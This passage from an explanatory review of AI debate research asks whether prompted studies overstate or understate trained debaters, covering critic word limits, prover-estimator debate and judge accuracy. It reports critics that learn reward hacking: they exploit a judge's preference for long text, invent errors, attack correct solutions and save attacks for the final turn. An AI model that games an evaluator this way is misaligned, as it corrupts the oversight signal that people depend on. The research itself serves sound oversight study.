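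The game's payoffs explain the contrast. The instruction to attack correct solutions agrees with the critic's reward, so training gave the critic no incentive to ignore it. Only the instruction to defend wrong solutions loses the critic votes. The DeepMind team calls this a mild stress test, because an instruction in a prompt is easier to unlearn than a deceptive habit from earlier training.

### Why the critics needed a word limit

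All of the DeepMind debates depended on a restriction. In preliminary runs without one, critiques grew much longer and the critic soon won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured long text. Proposer accuracy collapsed, because when the critic wins whatever the proposer writes, the proposer's reward no longer depends on being right.

The team responded by limiting critiques and rebuttals to 50, 100 or 150 words, with a penalty that grew with the number of words over the limit. They did not limit private reasoning. Accuracy was similar under all three limits, although at 150 words the critics became more aggressive and occasionally dominated. The MATH experiment, where critics kept hacking the judge, allowed up to 768 tokens per turn, several times as much text. This fits the idea that length matters, though the models and judges were also different.

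A short critique can be enough to expose an error. In one printed debate, the proposer minimised an expression by assuming that a certain sum could reach its lower bound. The critic replied, in fewer than 100 words, that at this value a cubic equation that should have three positive solutions would have only one real solution. The judge confirmed the point and rejected the answer. The team acknowledges, however, that the word limit may keep critics from clearly describing errors that take longer to explain, and the judge would then miss the subtle mistakes it most needs help finding.

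The team also had to find the limit by trial and error. Without an answer key, a developer could tell from the rewards alone that a critic was winning every debate. It would be much harder to notice that the limit was slightly too loose, or so tight that wrong solutions were slipping through. The team expects current models to hack the judge unless the rules restrain them.

Another remedy is to check the critic's objections. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) mentions large-scale training for mathematical reasoning in which one model critiques a proof and another critiques the critique. If the critic lost reward for baseless objections, it would have an incentive to concede when the solution was right, and would no longer have to argue a false side.

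### Prover-estimator debate

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) proposes a design that replaces the attacker with an estimator. A prover splits its claim into smaller ones, the estimator states how likely each is to be true, and the prover continues the debate on the one whose probability it thinks is most wrong. This is meant to defeat obfuscated arguments, because the estimator never has to find the flaw in a long chain of reasoning.

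In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained language models to play this game on QuALITY questions. They scored the estimator by the squared difference between its probability and the truth, as determined by much stronger models, GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash. An estimator scored this way never gains by calling a true claim false, so it has no false side to argue. It can avoid larger errors by always answering 0.5, which gives a squared error of 0.25 each time.

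The models learned very little. With Llama models of 1 billion parameters in both roles, the estimator's accuracy stayed around 0.6, with no clear upward trend. The prover's average reward was mostly negative, and it behaved almost the same as the untrained model. Models with 3 and 8 billion parameters did no better. In a printed debate between the 3-billion-parameter models, the prover's smaller claims drifted away from the original claim, and the estimator's estimates stayed near 0.5 throughout, although the estimator could read the story.

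Guan and Hou conclude that models cannot learn what the protocol's incentives favor through this kind of training, and that lack of scale is not the only reason. But the limitations they list suggest that scale was the problem. The models were small, the debates were shallow, and the largest model took four days to complete 120 rounds of training. They also updated the prover only once every five rounds, or at most 20 times in a run of 100, so the prover barely changed and the runs cannot show where training would lead it. They propose first making the truth labels reliable by using claims that software can check exactly, then collecting a set of coherent breakdowns from an untrained prover, then training the estimator by itself, and only then training the two jointly.

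## Do prompted studies overstate or understate trained debate?

Few projects have trained debaters. Most of the figures quoted for debate, such as the 88% accuracy of Khan and colleagues' human judges, come from models that were only prompted to argue. A developer who wants to train with debate needs to know whether to expect better or worse results. There are arguments for both, and another that the comparison itself is mistaken.

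### The case for overstatement

Prompted models argue for false answers less persuasively than they could. Training a model to win removes that handicap, so the true side faces a stronger opponent and judge accuracy falls. The evidence for these claims is uneven.

The handicap is well documented in older models. Khan's debaters often conceded on the false side, and GPT-4 consultants fooled people far less often than human consultants did. Carro and colleagues found that models also won more often when they argued for their own moral beliefs. In their consultancy sessions, consultants did better with a stance they believed, whether they had picked it or been assigned it, and the difference was clearest for o3. The handicap therefore seems to come from disbelief, since models that chose to give up their own view to suit the judge also did worse. Some of the effect may come from the judge's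 own opinion, because the judge chose the same stance on a given question in 77.7% of its consultancy verdicts.

Newer models may hold back less when assigned the false side. When Carro's group banned concessions in 2026, its Claude Opus 4.5 debaters seem to have argued that side well enough to mislead a small judge model. But a ban can stop a model from giving up without making it try its hardest, so it is unclear how much these debaters still held back.

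Training removes at least part of the handicap of arguing an assigned false side. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, critics stopped conceding even when their prompt told them to confirm correct solutions. Carro and colleagues cite psychological research in which practice made lying take less effort for people, which is consistent with the handicap being partly habit.

Willingness to argue a false side is easier to train than skill at it. After training, the DeepMind critics still attacked correct solutions mostly with quibbles that seldom won a majority of the judge's votes. The DeepMind team matched proposers and critics against opponents from slightly earlier and later in training. Critics improved consistently for about the first quarter of training, and proposers for about the first 40%. A critic that kept learning to lie better should have kept winning more often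 against the same proposer. The 100-word limit or the judge's ability to check the algebra may have stopped the critic from improving, so a critic with more room or a weaker judge might have gone further.

### A simple model of the argument

An invented model shows what the last step of the argument assumes. Suppose the judge sides with the true answer with probability

s(e + d), where s(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)).

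Here s is the logistic function, e is the advantage that truth gives a debater, and d is the false-side shortfall. The values in the table are illustrative.

| Situation | e | d | Judge accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted debaters | 0.8 | 0.5 | 79% |
| Training removes the shortfall and changes nothing else | 0.8 | 0 | 69% |
| Training also doubles the advantage of truth | 1.6 | 0 | 83% |
| Training also halves it, by teaching tricks that serve both sides | 0.4 | 0 | 60% |

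The case for overstatement depends on training leaving e roughly unchanged. If e rises from 0.8 to 1.3 and the shortfall disappears, judge accuracy does not change.

Training could raise e by teaching debaters to find better evidence, if there is more of it for true answers. It could also lower e by teaching them tricks that replace evidence. A debater with 150 words that uses 100 of them for confident assertions has only 50 left for quotations, which are the part of the speech that favours the truth. If a trick helps both sides equally and doesn't replace evidence, its effects cancel out in this model. Arnesen and colleagues similarly argue that rewarding a low-effort tactic should not make judges more accurate if the tactic is as persuasive for a falsehood as for the truth.

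Existing experiments mostly measure the sum of e and d. For example, Khan and colleagues gave each debater separate Elo ratings for correct and incorrect answers, and the gap between the two ratings corresponds to this sum on a different scale. One unit in the model is about 174 Elo points, so the prompted debaters in the table would have a gap of about 226 points. A debater with the same gap could be a poor liar, or the correct answers could be much easier to support than the incorrect ones.

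The calculation so far also assumes that the debater knows which answer is false. When the debater is mistaken, it is reluctant to defend the true answer, and the judge is right with probability s(e − d), or 57% here. Training that removes the shortfall would raise accuracy on those questions to 69%. If the debater knows 85% of the answers, the prompted figure is 75% overall, which still overstates trained accuracy. If it knows fewer than about 55%, the prompted figure understates trained accuracy. In practice, e is probably lower on questions that mislead the debater, but removing the shortfall would still raise accuracy on them.

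The argument is therefore strongest for questions that the debaters can answer reliably, which are also the questions where an overseer needs the least help.

### Accuracy rose when both sides trained

Arnesen and colleagues provide the most direct evidence against the argument that prompted studies overstate trained debate. They found that training debaters on both true and false answers raised judge accuracy by four percentage points. If accuracy rose from 75% to 79%, for example, the sum of e and d in the model would have grown by about 0.23. The advantage of truth would then have grown by about 0.23 plus the amount by which training reduced the shortfall.

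But Arnesen's team measured the four-point gain from the end of supervised training, so it is not the difference between prompted and trained debaters. By then the model had imitated more than two thousand speeches, many of them committed arguments for false answers, which may have removed most of its reluctance. If so, the later training had little reluctance left to remove, and the gain mainly shows that practice improved the model's use of evidence. Comparing the trained debaters with the original Llama model, using the same judge and questions, would test the overstatement argument more directly.

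The result also comes from a small model and from stories in which true answers may be easier to support. Radhakrishnan's larger Claude 2 debaters became more persuasive with training, but he found no strong link between their ratings and judge accuracy. The two projects suggest that training need not lower accuracy, and so that the overstatement argument is not always right. They do not show how a much stronger debater would behave.

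### A debater that can choose may drop the false answer

A second reply is that trained debaters would rarely need the skill that prompted debaters lack, because Irving and colleagues' proposal did not force debaters to lie. If a true answer is easier to defend, a model rewarded for winning will learn to choose it.

The DeepMind experiment with misleading instructions supports this. Proposers told to plant a wrong answer in each solution eventually solved the problems properly instead. The DeepMind team suggests that proposers trained without a critic spent about the first 20% of training learning to ignore the instruction. A study of those proposers at the start of training would have found that they lied clumsily, and readers might have worried that training would make them better at it, when in fact it led them to stop lying.

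The reply depends on truth having the advantage on the question being debated, and the average advantage can be positive even when truth is at a disadvantage on many questions. Suppose that e is 2 on half of the questions and −0.4 on the other half, where misleading evidence is easier to find than good evidence. The average is still 0.8. The table also includes a shortfall of 0.5 for the prompted debaters.

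| Questions | Judge accuracy, prompted (d = 0.5) | Judge accuracy, no shortfall (d = 0) | Answer that a skilled debater would choose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth easier to defend (e = 2) | 92% | 88% | True |
| Falsehood easier to defend (e = −0.4) | 52% | 40% | False |

The prompted study suggests that truth has a slight edge on the harder half of the questions, so an experimenter would predict that a debater free to choose would pick the true answer every time. But if prompted debaters didn't fall short when arguing the false side, the false answer would win more often on that harder half. A small error in judge accuracy therefore leads to a large error in predicting which answers the model learns to give.

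Letting one debater choose what to argue can also leave the other debater arguing the false side. In proposer and critic training, once the proposer is usually right, the critic is usually on the false side. If the critic argues that side poorly, this protects the judge from being talked out of correct verdicts, and training the critic removes some of that protection.

### The case for understatement

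Prompted debaters also argue badly for true answers, which was the main cause of the human judges' mistakes in Khan and colleagues' debates. The model above hides this inside e. Let E be the advantage of truth when both sides do their best, and let u be the shortfall of the debater on the true side. Then e = E − u, and the judge is right with probability

s(E + d − u).

If the two shortfalls are equal, a prompted study gives the same accuracy as a trained one. Prompted studies overstate accuracy only when the false side is further below its best than the true side is. This seems likely for an assistant trained to be honest, because that training gives it a reason to hold back only on the false side. It is less likely for a model that just has no practice at debating.

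Prompted studies may also understate the value of rebuttals. Rebuttals have added little when prompted models debate, but Elasky and colleagues left open whether they would matter in training, and they did matter in the DeepMind runs with a weakened judge. If debaters need training before they can use an exchange well, prompted studies leave out the part of debate that the 2018 argument relied on.

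Selecting the best of several speeches does not fill this gap, because it can only pick arguments the model already makes. Arcadia Alignment found that selecting stronger critiques added almost nothing on average, but its researchers caution against drawing strong conclusions from this, because an optimised critic may become useful only after the proposer has learned to exploit an ordinary one. They would look for that effect on harder questions or with a much more heavily optimised proposer.

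The best evidence that prompted studies understate trained debate concerns judge hacking. The DeepMind team found that the main benefit of debate, a judge that stays reliable for longer, emerges during training, so an experiment on untrained models cannot show it.

Suppose, with invented figures, that before training, the judge approves correct solutions 50 percentage points more often than wrong ones without a critic, and 55 points more often with one. After training, the gap is 5 points without a critic and 45 with one. A prompted study would measure the critic's benefit as 5 points, but after training the benefit would be 40 points.

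Asking only whether the final answer is correct may also hold debate back. In the DeepMind experiment, a critic could find a real error in a proposer's reasoning without showing that the answer was wrong, because faulty reasoning can still reach the right number. The judge then had to solve the problem itself to be sure, which the DeepMind team notes removes some of the advantage of having to check only one disputed step. Prompted experiments that score final answers have the same limit, so both kinds of study may understate what debate could do if the judge ruled on the disputed step.

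### What critics learn under the same pressure

Critics learn to make unfounded attacks under the same pressure that makes them useful. Critics in the MATH experiment called every solution wrong, including the correct ones, and the DeepMind critics that faced a weakened judge invented errors. In preliminary runs without a word limit, the DeepMind critic won on almost every problem by exploiting the judge's preference for long text.

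Prompted studies show neither this harm nor the benefit. Elasky's critics were not rewarded for winning and could agree with a solution, and adding them hardly changed how often judges rejected correct answers. A developer who relied on that result would not expect critics to talk judges out of correct verdicts.

Critics may also learn to exploit a judge sooner than they learn to help it. Critics that the DeepMind team rewarded for convincing the judge of the true verdict improved only slowly. The team thinks persuading a judge of the truth is considerably harder to learn than pointing out mistakes or exploiting the judge's blind spots.

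Some of the apparent understatement may also come from how researchers develop training runs. The DeepMind team abandoned versions of the game that failed, including ones without word limits and ones that allowed a draw, and its published comparison uses the rules that remained. Someone who trained debaters with the first rules they thought of might get worse results than a prompted study would suggest.

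A prompted study could overstate the value of debate if it doesn't suitably limit the critic. The DeepMind result does not show that prompted studies usually err by understating it.

### Judge accuracy and proposer accuracy

The third position is that both arguments compare the wrong things. Most prompted studies measure how often the judge is right before any debate training, whereas developers want training to produce a model whose own answers are right. On this view, the judge's accuracy neither overstates nor understates the accuracy of the trained model's answers, because the two are different quantities.

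Arcadia Alignment points out that the judge only has to favour correct solutions consistently enough, on average, to push the proposer towards them. Two judges with the same accuracy can differ greatly in how well they do this.

| | Approves correct solutions | Approves wrong solutions | Judge accuracy | Advantage of a correct solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient judge | 100% | 80% | 80% | 20 points |
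| Strict judge | 75% | 5% | 80% | 70 points |

Both judges are wrong equally often, but a proposer gains three and a half times as much from being right under the strict judge as under the other. Reporting only accuracy would hide this difference. Elasky's team partly avoids this by reporting separate results for how judges treat correct and wrong solutions.

In the MATH experiment, the weak judge's verdicts became much less accurate during training while the proposer's solutions kept improving. A prompted study would have overstated the judge's later accuracy, but someone who expected better solutions would still have been right.

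The DeepMind team suggests that how quickly a judge becomes less reliable during training may matter more than how reliable it is at the start, although a less reliable judge also slows learning. In their runs, a weakened judge that read a critique and a rebuttal started out worse than the normal judge that read only a critique. Both then deteriorated at a similar rate, and the proposers they trained became almost equally accurate. A prompted study can measure a judge's initial reliability but not how quickly it declines.

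Prompted studies still matter under this position, because a judge that cannot tell right solutions from wrong ones will give a useless reward from the first step of training. Elasky and colleagues describe their test as a check on only one prerequisite. They contrast it with a published sketch of a safety case for debate, which also depends on assumptions about whether training converges, whether models explore enough strategies and whether dishonest debaters can hide errors in complicated arguments. They propose asking, before anyone deploys debate, whether the critic is better than the judge at recognising errors and whether the judge checks what the critic claims.

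Their check tests the players only as they are at the time. If training makes the critic less honest, or makes the judge's habit of checking more important, a pairing that passed at the start could fail later. Repeating the check on copies of the model saved during training, using a few problems with known answers, would show when this happens.

The objection to calling the comparison mistaken is that developers need some way to choose a debate format. If results from untrained debaters reliably predicted which formats would train well, the difference between the two quantities would matter much less in practice. Researchers disagree about how well those results predict this.

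### How well can experiments without training predict training?

The group that trained Qwen3-30B-A3B on MATH problems is more cautious. They argue that counting correct verdicts in ordinary debates shows only which behaviour the reward favours at the start of training. Selection can show a little of how behaviour changes after that, but not the very rare behaviour that reinforcement learning can bring out. The group also tried showing a model its past debates and asking it to adapt. The debaters reasoned openly about how to persuade the judge, but the results did not look like what the researchers expected from reinforcement learning.

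They still found simple prompted experiments useful for preparing a training run, and used them to improve the debaters' and judge's instructions until the reward more closely matched the correctness of solutions.

The group also separates the choices that determine how debaters first behave (prompts and starting weights) from those that determine what training pushes them towards (the order of speeches, the information each player sees and the basis for the reward). The researchers expect long training to erase much of the effect of the prompts, but they hope that lessons about the rules will last.

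Two other results fit this distinction. By the end of training, the DeepMind critics behaved the same way whether their prompt asked for honesty or for the strongest attack, so an experiment comparing those two prompts without training would have been misleading. But prompting did expose a problem with the rules in Carro and colleagues' sequential debates, where the second speaker usually had an advantage. In the longer format of the MATH experiment, where the critic had the last word, trained critics learned to save their attack for the final turn. Researchers could have predicted an advantage from speaking last using the prompted result, but not how critics would exploit it.

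Arcadia Alignment has more confidence in experiments without training. Its researchers regard selection as a test that a debate format should pass before anyone runs reinforcement learning. Selection lets them increase the pressure on the proposer, the critic or the rebuttal separately, which is hard to do when all three are trained at once, and it avoids noise from settings such as the learning rate. Because selection produced judge hacking on programming problems, they expect it to reveal at least some of the failures that training would cause.

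They claim only that accuracy may change in a similar way as optimisation increases, not that the final accuracies will match. They plan to compare their predictions with full training runs.

Both groups therefore treat selection as an approximation to the early part of training, but they disagree about how much that part reveals. The clearest test so far is whether the critic has to train at all. Arcadia's selection results suggest that a fixed critic is enough, while the DeepMind team's preliminary runs suggest that it is not. The MATH group mentions forthcoming work by a team at Arcadia suggesting that a fixed critic may do better than a trained one in a similar setting. If that result holds, the selection results will have been a correct guide to training on this point. The DeepMind result might then reflect the particular models that served as fixed critics, or the much longer training.

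Selection can be expensive, which is a practical reason for caution. Arcadia Alignment spent about $500 per question on its longest debates, and at that rate 28 questions would cost about $14,000. The MATH group estimated the cost of a 100-step training run with its smaller model at about $250. These figures are for different models and aren't directly comparable, but they show that avoiding training does not always save money. Selection has the advantage of working with models whose weights the researchers cannot change.

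### When each error is likely

A prompted result can therefore overstate or understate the trained one, depending on how the developer intends to train. The table gives the likely direction of the error for four conditions. The entries are inferences from the experiments and the model above, and most rest on one or two projects. "Critic's value" means how much more accurate the proposer becomes with a critic than without one.

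| Condition in training | Likely error in the prompted result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| **Judge strength:** nearly perfect before training | Small | A critic can add little |
| **Judge strength:** much weaker than the debaters | Judge accuracy too high, critic's value too low | Both players learn to exploit the judge, but a proposer without an opponent does so faster |
| **Choice of side:** assigned | Judge accuracy too high if the false side held back more than the true side, too low if it held back less | Training reduces both shortfalls |
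| **Choice of side:** free | Expected accuracy of the chosen answers too low where truth is easier to defend, too high where a falsehood is | The debater learns to choose whichever answer wins |
| **Limits on the critic:** none | Judge accuracy and critic's value both too high | The critic can learn to win whatever the proposer writes |
| **Limits on the critic:** short critiques | Critic's value too low | The judge stays reliable for longer while the proposer trains |
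| **Amount of optimisation:** light | Small | The debaters have not moved far from their prompted behaviour |
| **Amount of optimisation:** heavy | Critic's value too low while the limits on the critic hold, too high once it finds a way round them | Protection against a dishonest proposer and attacks on correct solutions both develop during training |
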